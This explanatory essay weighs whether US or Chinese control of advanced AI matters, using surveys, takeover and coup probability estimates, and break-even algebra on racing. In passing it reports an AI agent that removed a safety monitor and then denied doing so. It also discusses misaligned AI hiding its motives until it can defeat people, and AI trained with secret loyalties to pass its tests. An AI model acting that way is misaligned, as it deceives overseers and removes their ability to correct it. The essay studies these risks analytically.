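Most of the world's people are neither American nor Chinese, and they don't much trust either country to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports a survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 37% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 48% did not. For China the figures were 27% and 60%. The European Union, which is not ahead of either country in building AI, was trusted most, with 53% and 34%.

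Answers varied widely around these medians. More people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, while only 7% trusted it in Japan. At least six in ten people trusted the United States in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, but people in most European countries tended to distrust it. Americans were split on their own government, with 44% trusting it and 47% distrusting it. The question was about regulating AI, which is very different from using it to rule the world, and people's answers closely followed their general opinion of each country. Still, the results show that a preference for American control is common outside America but far from universal.

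Foreigners might also fear different things from each country. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* imagines a Chinese AI that treats Confucian ideas as best for China and leaves other countries alone unless they threaten it. An American AI, in the same scenario, might treat democracy as right for everyone and spreading it as a duty. The participant finds American values more appealing, but worries that believing they are universal makes it more likely that one power will dominate the world. China's claims to Taiwan and the freedoms it has taken from Hong Kong are reasons to doubt that it would leave its neighbours alone.

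The United States, though a democracy, has also done terrible things abroad. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist recalls the anti-communist killings of 1965 and 1966, which took between 500,000 and 1 million Indonesian lives and had Western encouragement and intelligence support. A co-author of the essay agrees that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but argues that such operations depended on secrecy because they violated American principles. The government later declassified documents about them, and people can now condemn them openly.

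Another commenter warns liberals against excusing every liberal crime as a betrayal of liberalism while treating communist crimes as the natural result of communism. The author replies that communist parties deliberately removed courts, elections and a free press, so they had fewer ways to discover and correct what they had done. That difference is real, but in Indonesia the correction came after the victims were dead. Indonesians had no vote in American elections, and people outside America would have no vote on how an American government used its AI.

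## How probable the outcomes between full alignment and total loss of control are

Even a large difference between American and Chinese control would hardly matter if nobody controlled AI. Its importance depends on how likely people are to stay in charge, and on whether their AI would obey them, serve their government or act on its own values. Many people have estimated the chance of an AI takeover, but very few have estimated the chances of the outcomes between takeover and full alignment.

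Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing humanity. Nobody has a better method for the other outcomes, so the figures are informed opinions, and they differ widely.

### Estimates of AI takeover

People who work on AI often compare their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe for humanity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists estimates of 50% from Paul Christiano and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and 80% from Dan Hendrycks, who drafted an AI safety bill in California. Hendrycks's estimate had risen from 20% in two years.

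Most AI researchers give much lower numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a large survey of them that began in 2016. In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, while a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean to 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

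Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to the audience at an hour-long Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose between broad ranges such as 40–60%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Most of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

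In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2% if AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. These estimates don't include cases where an AI takes power without killing that many people.

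Some of the more careful estimates concern takeover itself. In the 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Carl Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. This figure left out futures in which people willingly share their society with AIs. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, because he expected the world to have decades longer to prepare. His reasons for not being more pessimistic were that developers work up from weaker systems and can create situations that tempt an AI to reveal bad motives, and that a misaligned AI would have to keep producing work that people rated highly, including work on alignment, until it was strong enough to defeat them.

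Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a similar estimate in *My AI Opinions*. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. He would say 50% if companies cared about safety only as much as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. His main reason for hope is that AI might become able to solve the alignment problem before it becomes able to take over. His main worry about this is that solving the problem may take philosophical judgment, which is harder to train than skill at tasks with clear right answers.

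Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives no probabilities in his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, but he explains why he thinks a takeover has become less likely. When current models misbehave, he argues, they usually do the task badly or cut corners, and they rarely pretend to do it while pursuing an unrelated plan. Developers can therefore use one copy of a model to check another without expecting the two to conspire. The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it fits this view less well, although an agent can hide a shortcut without having a long-term plan. Barak accepts that scheming might still appear in more capable models.

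### Estimates of people seizing power

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has given one of the few estimates of how likely people are to seize power using AI. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he puts the chance of this happening in the United States at 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". His estimate for a takeover by AI itself is about the same. The coup estimate covers the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

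Davidson thinks several of the conditions for a coup are likely. A few companies will probably control the best AI, their chief executives face few effective checks, and most of these executives will want a little more influence. He mentions Elon Musk, who altered the instructions behind his company's chatbot, Grok, to make it promote political views he liked.

He is less sure that anyone would try to give an AI secret loyalties, or that the plan would work. The military will probably use hundreds of different AI systems, and the plotters would have to spread the loyalty through all of them without anyone noticing. Two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each would give a combined probability of 16%, and he settles on roughly 10%. He then wonders whether the figure should be higher, because a company's leader and a president could each attempt a coup.

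Alexander worries less about a coup by a company than one by a government, because a chief executive would need accomplices among the alignment and security staff. Davidson thinks fewer people might be enough. If the people who gave the AI its loyalties could read the code that others used to test it, they could train it to pass their tests. The risk therefore depends largely on whether AI companies keep the two groups apart. Alexander expects Americans to have many chances to discover and prevent a government coup.

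Davidson also thinks the risk is higher in countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia. He gives no figure for them, although it would matter at least as much as the American figure when comparing either country with the United States.

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies, a group that includes the United States, India and Germany, will turn authoritarian by 2040. When the question didn't specify the pace of AI, the median expert expected no change. These figures cover any slide into authoritarian rule, including one that a later election could reverse, so they don't measure the probability of permanent rule through loyal AI.

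Another expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), seems much more alarming. Its 272 experts took part in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. They thought there was a more than 10% chance that "power centralization" would cause catastrophic harm within five years, even if companies and governments took practical steps to prevent it.

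That covers much more than Davidson's risk, though it looks like the same risk in a sixth of the time. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits in its definition of power centralization. Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such a dictatorship might belong in the same category as 100 million deaths instead, and that experts may have pictured different harms. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the same $100 billion, or just 50 deaths, as the threshold for a much smaller kind of disaster. Its median expert thinks such a disaster has a 62% chance of happening by 2050.

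One commenter in an online discussion gave about a 40% chance that either a few people hold extreme power and democracy is gone, or humanity gradually loses its influence as AI takes over more work and decisions. The commenter gave 20% to AI that schemes against people, and perhaps 10% to a direct takeover after developers have added safeguards. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can worry a great deal about AI and still think takeover is the smaller danger.

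### Estimates of a good outcome

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that he expects an AI takeover and human extinction if things continue as they are. He gives a roughly 25–30% chance to a better future in which countries agree to limit AI development, use special hardware to check that nobody is cheating, and decide democratically what values the most powerful AIs should have.

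The 70–75% probability he leaves for outcomes other than the good future he describes covers more than AI takeover. For example, one company's leaders could rule the world through obedient AI.

Barak thinks AI will more likely than not turn out very well. Alexander sees a 40% chance that life in 2100 will seem like utopia to the people living it, and a 20% chance that it would also seem like utopia to us. The futures that would seem like utopia only to the people living in them include some where people are happy but have given up important parts of human life.

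Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes benefits that experts expect from rapid progress, including a ten-year increase in life expectancy. It does not estimate how likely a good future is overall, and life expectancy could rise that much even under a dictatorship.

### An estimate that includes partial misalignment

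Alexander is unusual in giving a figure for outcomes between extinction and success. If the first unstoppable AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else will permanently limit what people can become. That works out as follows:

- 20% for AIs that want to eliminate humanity;
- 24% for a lasting loss of human potential, which is 30% of the remaining 80%;
- 56% for everything else.

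So he thinks the middle outcomes are slightly more likely than the outcome most people mean by doom. But his 24% covers a partly misaligned AI, an AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values, and a war or plague on the way to superintelligence. He doesn't say how he would divide it among the three.

The 56% also includes some dictatorships. Alexander shares the hope that a secure ruler would have little reason for brutality, and expects things would probably go fine after most successful coups. Someone who objects to living under a dictator, even a kind one, would count fewer of those futures as successes.

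Alexander also admits that his numbers are rough. His p(doom) was 20% before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic. He now sees a 40% chance of a well-designed pause, which might suggest lowering his p(doom) to about 12%. He has kept it at 20% because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger and is more likely in worlds that were safer anyway. He admits he may also be attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low". Small differences between forecasters mean very little if someone who has thought this hard about the subject can't choose confidently between 12% and 20%.

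### Why the numbers cannot be subtracted

Subtracting Shulman's 20% for an AI takeover and Davidson's 10% for a human one leaves 70%, which could still include bad outcomes, because "no takeover" only means that AI hasn't seized power from people. Shulman said that without a takeover, "some set of human institutions" would have approved the path civilisation took. He thought this would probably preserve a good deal of diversity, but those institutions could include the Chinese Politburo.

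Outcomes can also overlap. A president might use an AI army to cancel an election and then lose control of the army. That would count both as a coup and as an AI takeover. The chance of at least one of two events is

*P*(coup) + *P*(takeover) − *P*(both)

and Davidson's two figures of 10% therefore give anything from 10% to 20%. He doesn't say how often he expects both to happen.

Barak warns that his bad scenarios overlap. They include catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a few people taking power, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries. Another is a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems add up to a disaster, and he guesses that this is the most likely way for things to go badly. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack. The American government restricts the best models to AI companies and national security,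 China begins a secret programme of its own, and one side strikes first because it thinks its advantage won't last. Both countries' AIs could obey every order in this scenario, so it would count as "no takeover" even if it ended in nuclear war.

The risk categories in the Delphi study overlap so much that adding their probabilities makes no sense. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If governments and companies take no new measures, the experts give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks, and those 18 alone would add up to at least 180%.

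Forecasters also use different dates and assumptions. The Delphi figures stop in 2030, the forecasts about democracies in 2040, and the panel's forecasts of mass death in 2100. The Harvard audience had to assume that nobody would restrain AI companies, while Alexander allows for the safety work those companies do. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older comparison of such forecasts, warns that most of them "aren't directly comparable".

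Researchers could avoid most of these problems by asking one group of people a single question with answers that don't overlap. They could ask, for example, whose wishes the most powerful AIs will follow twenty years after AI first outperforms humans at nearly everything. The answers would include humanity as a whole, the AIs' operators, a state or its rulers, and nobody. Forecasters who chose "nobody" could then say whether the AIs would still have values they had learned from people. The question needs to specify a time because an AI that obeys humanity as a whole in 2035 could escape human control in 2045.

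### The expected controller effect

With such forecasts, anyone could calculate how much the controlling nation matters overall. The expected controller effect is the difference that swapping the nation makes to each outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added up:

Σ *P*(*o*) × (*V*(*o*, A) − *V*(*o*, B))

Here *P*(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o*, and the part in brackets is the controller effect from the swap test. The outcomes must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. The formula uses the same probabilities for both nations, although racing could change them.

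The outcomes have to describe what the AI is like and whom it serves, without specifying how well things turn out. Alexander's "regime with abhorrent values" would be terrible in either country by definition, so swapping the nation would seem to change very little. The important national difference may be how often each country ends up with such a regime. The outcome "an AI that is loyal to a state" allows for that difference, because its value under each nation is an average over the good and bad regimes that might control the AI. Kokotajlo's "better future" can't go straight into the formula either, because it also specifies how well things turn out.

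All the numbers in the table are invented. The differences are in points on a 100-point scale, and two imaginary forecasters, a moderate and a pessimist, agree on them.

| Outcome | Difference between nations | Moderate's probability | Moderate's result | Pessimist's probability | Pessimist's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full alignment | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 1% | 0.02 |
| The AI obeys its operator | 20 | 40% | 8.0 | 3% | 0.60 |
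| The AI is loyal to a state | 30 | 10% | 3.0 | 1% | 0.30 |
| The AI escapes with inherited values | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 5% | 0.10 |
| The AI escapes and keeps nothing | 0 | 30% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **11.4** | **100%** | **1.02** |

Full alignment has a difference of zero by definition. The figure used here is 2 because a real AI would only come close to full alignment, and might still settle some disputed questions in its builder's favour.

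The nation is worth 11.4 points for the moderate and 1.02 for the pessimist, about an eleventh as much. Obedient and loyal AI account for 11 of the moderate's points and 0.9 of the pessimist's, so the nation's worth depends almost entirely on how likely people are to have an AI that does what they or their government wants. The moderate thinks there is a 50% chance of that, and the pessimist 4%.

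The two forecasters disagree about the chance of keeping control of the AI, but hardly at all about the difference between nations such as China and America. If the AI doesn't escape, that difference averages about 19 points for the moderate and 18 for the pessimist.

An optimist might also care less than the moderate about which nation leads. Suppose the optimist gives 80% to full alignment, 10% to obedient AI, 2% to state loyalty, 3% to escape with inherited values and 5% to escape with none. The total is then about 4.3 points. Which nation leads matters most to people who expect developers to make AI obedient but not good.

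The escaped AI with inherited values is the row that nobody has good evidence for. If the difference there were 20 points instead of 2, the moderate's total would rise by about a sixth, from 11.4 to 13.2, and the pessimist's would nearly double, from 1.02 to 1.92.

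## When favouring one nation is worth a higher risk of losing control

Racing might make America more likely to lead, but it might also raise the risk of an AI takeover. How much extra risk is worth accepting depends on how different an American-led future would be from a Chinese-led one, and simple algebra gives the limit.

### The break-even point

Let *p* be the chance of an AI takeover and *q* the chance that one's own nation leads if there is no takeover. Let *A* be the value of the future that nation would lead, and *B* the value of the future its rival would lead. If a takeover is worth nothing, the expected value is

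(1 − *p*) × [*q* × *A* + (1 − *q*) × *B*]

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose *p* is 20%, *q* is 60%, *A* is 80 and *B* is 60. The part in square brackets comes to 72, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 57.6. Now suppose a crash programme would raise *q* to 80%, which lifts the part in brackets to 76. The programme breaks even at the takeover risk *p*′ where

(1 − *p*′) × 76 = 57.6

which is about 24.2%. So the nation should accept at most about 4 extra points of takeover risk. If the rival's future were worth only 20, the part in brackets would rise from 56 to 68, and the limit would be about 14 points.

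In general, the most extra risk worth accepting to raise *q* to *q*′ is

(1 − *p*) × (*q*′ − *q*) × (*A* − *B*) / [*q*′ × *A* + (1 − *q*′) × *B*]

The table gives this limit in percentage points for the same programme, with one's own future still worth 80.

| Takeover risk before racing | Rival's future worth 60 | Rival's future worth 20 | Rival's future worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 16.8 | 23.8 |
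| 20% | 4.2 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| 95% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Each column is a fixed share of the chance of avoiding a takeover: about 5%, 18% and 25%. Pessimists think that chance is smaller, so they should accept less extra risk.

How far racing raises *q* matters as much as the gap between the futures. American developers already lead, so *q* may be high without racing. If racing only raised it from 85% to 90%, with *p* at 20% and *B* at 60, the limit would be about 1 point. If China responded by racing just as hard, *q* might not rise at all, in which case any extra risk would bring no benefit.

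The limit rises steeply for someone who thinks life under the rival would be worse than no human future. With *B* at −20 and the original programme, it is about 27 points. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Officials could tolerate that much risk without believing the slogan, since valuing the rival's future at 20 is enough.

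niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, tried something more elaborate, a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges. To niplav's own surprise, racing came out better than not racing. That is a useful warning against assuming that any risk of takeover settles the matter, but the answer depends on the ranges, and nobody has measured how much a race would raise *p*.

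### Whether a Chinese lead would itself raise the risk

The formula uses the same takeover risk whichever nation leads. Participants in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* ("x risk" means existential risk), a thread on the online forum LessWrong, disagree about whether that is right. The person who started the thread expected that governments would at some point have to shut down or take over profitable AI projects, and doubted that America would.

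One participant replied that the harm of a Chinese win was "somewhat evenly split", with perhaps two fifths coming from a higher risk of misaligned AI takeover and three fifths from a worse future if there was no takeover. With *A* at 80 and *B* at 60, a Chinese lead would produce that split if it raised takeover risk from 20% to about 31%. The expected value would fall by about 23 points, 9 from the higher takeover risk and 14 from the worse future.

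If so, raising America's chance of leading by 20 percentage points would itself cut the overall takeover risk by a little over 2 points, which would offset part of the danger from racing.

But the same participant pointed out a problem with the split. China is most likely to win if the race is close, and a close race probably leads everyone to cut more corners. Some of the two fifths may therefore come from the closeness of the race, and would remain if America won an equally close one.

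The thread contains several reasons why Chinese control might matter in itself. American laboratories may be more likely to spend time and money on keeping AI under control, and people who worry about AI have more influence over them. One participant also doubts that China would tolerate a prominent critic like Eliezer Yudkowsky or protect whistleblowers.

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* offers evidence on the other side, citing Chinese court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI and China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips after America lifted its ban on selling them. Both slow China's AI companies, which suggests that Beijing will put other goals ahead of AI progress. But protecting jobs and a domestic chip industry is quite different from stopping a dangerous model.

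Another participant in the thread has seen the same people say in one setting that they fear China would raise the risk of takeover, and in another that they fear its values. The participant suspects that many choose whichever reason will persuade the listener. The two-fifths figure is one person's rough guess.

### Spending a lead on safety

Some people want America to lead in AI mainly because a lead would give its developers time to pause and fix safety problems. Suppose American developers are a year ahead when their best model begins to deceive them. They could stop building anything more capable for ten months, put their staff and existing models to work on the problem, and still be ahead. If their lead were only two months, the same pause would let China overtake them.

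Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024. In *The free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, he wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", and he thought a tight race was the most dangerous situation. One participant in the LessWrong thread supports policies that help America stay ahead partly for this reason, since America could then slow down without China's agreement. This reason matters somewhat more to them than whether an obedient AI is under Washington or Beijing, but they wouldn't be surprised to reverse that ranking within six months.

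Anthropic's *2028* (2026) advocates a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Chinese models were recently about seven months behind on average. The company argues that neck-and-neck competition would push firms to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from the policies it recommends.

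A formal model supports part of the argument. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that can trade safety for speed while developing a dangerous military technology. Races were usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly increased the chance of winning. Learning about a rival's abilities could raise or lower the risk, because states might discover that they were close or far apart.

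How large a lead America needs depends on how much time and money safety takes. People at AI laboratories suggested to Astral Codex Ten that the safety testing in proposed laws would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, including delay and staff. Outside audits and checks on the location of chips might add another 1%. Almost any lead would leave room for that. The LessWrong thread discusses Ryan Greenblatt's view that spending 5% more than short-term commercial interest would justify might bring the chance of a takeover down to about 50%, which is still an enormous risk. Another participant asked what it would take to reach 25%, 10% or 1%. A long lead is worth having mainly if the answer is many months of work.

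A country with a lead in AI may not use it to slow down. Several companies share the American lead over China, and one that paused alone might be overtaken by an American rival within weeks. Unless the government or an agreement among the companies made them all pause, the time available for a pause would depend on the first American developer's lead over the second. The companies' record isn't encouraging either. *China won't win the AI race* notes that they ignored a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and that in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures.

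How America gets its lead also matters. Anthropic's main proposals are to tighten controls on chip exports and to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. These would slow China without requiring American developers to work any faster. If they raised *q* and did not change *p*, they would pass the break-even test no matter how small the difference between the two futures. Loosening safety rules to speed up American developers would be much harder to justify.

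### Tegmark's suicide race

Even slowing China can provoke a reaction. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark attacks what he calls the "entente delusion". Under the entente strategy, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei had described, a coalition of democracies would build AI quickly and block its rivals' access to chips. It would then use military superiority and offers to share AI's benefits to get its rivals to give up competing.

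Tegmark, however, thinks that if the West pursues this strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. Artificial general intelligence will then probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser.

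The break-even formula shows how much this depends on Tegmark's forecast. If racing raised takeover risk from 20% to 90%, the 70-point increase would be far above every limit in the table, even the one that applies if the rival's future is worth nothing. If racing raised the risk by only 2 points, the entente strategy could be worth the added risk. Tegmark bases his forecast on his research group's work on AI safety and on the lack of any published plan he finds convincing. Several commenters think there are decent plans, and expert estimates of takeover risk vary widely enough to be consistent with both views.

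One commenter argues that racing can make sense even when an AI takeover is very likely. Suppose China will race whatever America does, so the takeover risk is 70% either way. Restraint by America then wouldn't lower the risk, while racing would improve its chance of leading if humans keep control. America should therefore consider how much risk its own decision adds, which may be small even when the total risk is high.

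Whether China would race anyway is therefore a crucial question. Rendall and his co-authors conclude that China doesn't yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and that the story of a race comes mostly from America. They also warn that the story could become self-fulfilling. Their view fits the figures for private investment in 2025, which *China won't win the AI race* puts at $285.9 billion in America and $12.4 billion in China. But a country that badly wants to win may still invest less because it has less money available.

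Tegmark wants both countries to build "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps with particular goals, such as discovering drugs or preventing road deaths. Companies would have to prove that a system was safe before releasing it, much as drug makers do. The rules would also cover the development of the most dangerous systems. He notes that regulators require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001% per hour, and he wants similarly quantitative guarantees for general AI.

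He doesn't think this needs a treaty at first. Neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting a company in its own country build something that would overthrow it. Each could ban uncontrollable AI at home for selfish reasons, and the two could then press other countries to follow.

Commenters found two weak points in Tegmark's proposal. First, a leader may prefer risking a loss of control to letting a rival win, and could enforce strict rules on consumer products while running a secret military project. Second, a regulator can't tell from the word "controllable" whether a general assistant would be permitted. Tegmark answers that the company must prove that its system is controllable. This rule is clear, but it could keep many useful systems off the market.

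### How a large lead could start a war

Rendall and colleagues add war to the calculation. They describe a triple risk in which a country that races could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of AI. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. A hidden cyberattack could also disable one government's defences without its knowledge, and both might then enter a crisis expecting to win.

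A country that seeks a large enough lead in AI to be able to slow down later could provoke its rivals. *Please don't win the AI race* asks what would have happened if America had begun building a device that could shoot down every Soviet nuclear missile. The Soviet Union would have had to act before the device was finished. China could see a commanding American lead in AI as a similar threat, even if America only wanted time for safety research.

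Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. But Aschenbrenner wanted America to "cash in" its lead at that point by putting extra work into alignment. China would have to watch America keep its most powerful systems in the laboratory for months and trust that America was not about to use them.

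They also question other parts of his plan. America would have to persuade or force China to accept its safety rules, or disarm it without unacceptable harm. America would also have to want a safety regime, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Finally, an American monopoly could give an American leader the means to become a dictator, which would lower *A*.

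If the future after a nuclear war is also worth roughly nothing, the limits in the table apply to the combined increase in the risks of takeover and war. A programme that added 3 points of takeover risk and 3 points of war risk would fail the test in the first example, although it would pass on takeover risk alone.

### Agreements between states

A nation can also try to lower *p* by agreement. In the first example, with the rival's future worth 60, raising *q* to 80% at no extra risk would lift the expected value from 57.6 to 60.8. An agreement that left *q* at 60% would match that if it cut takeover risk from 20% to about 15.6%. With the rival's future worth 20, it would have to cut the risk to about 3%. People who see a large difference between the two futures therefore need an agreement to reduce risk much more before they prefer it to a lead.

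They also lose more if the other side cheats. Suppose an agreement that holds would cut takeover risk to 10%, while one that China secretly broke would leave the risk at 20% and reduce America's chance of leading to 30%. If a future led by China is worth 60, signing is better for America than doing nothing when the agreement has at least a 40% chance of holding. If that future is worth 20, the agreement needs at least a 72% chance. Better inspections could therefore help people who disagree deeply about China agree to sign.

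Inspecting AI is hard. Large data centres are visible, but better algorithms may eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary hardware. A commenter on Tegmark's post thinks governments would then need to monitor even home computers, and doubts they would do it. Rendall and colleagues also worry about better algorithms and don't expect hardware restrictions to work forever. A delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to solve alignment.

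The research group LawAI proposes that America and China jointly run the world's best AI laboratory, so that both get transformative AI at the same time and neither has to fear falling behind. Each would see most of what the other was doing, although either could keep a secret project at home. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) reject the whole approach and argue that global AI safety depends on continued American leadership.

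A lead may also make an agreement easier to reach. Anthropic says talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is well ahead. A participant in the LessWrong thread adds that America would be more willing to stop if it felt secure, and that a warning about extinction would sound more sincere from the country giving up first place. But a country far behind may suspect the leader of using an agreement to preserve its advantage.

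The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported plans for a dialogue on superintelligence by November. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, just after America tightened its limits on chip exports, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

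Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A promise about weapons could make an accidental war less likely, but it wouldn't stop either country from training an AI it couldn't control.

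Sharing safety research requires much less trust. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, America gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. America could publish a method for keeping AI under control without waiting for China to sign an agreement. The method would also help the Chinese government make its AI more obedient. But an American who thinks a Chinese-led future is better than an AI takeover should still want China to have the method, unless it would also make China much more likely to lead.
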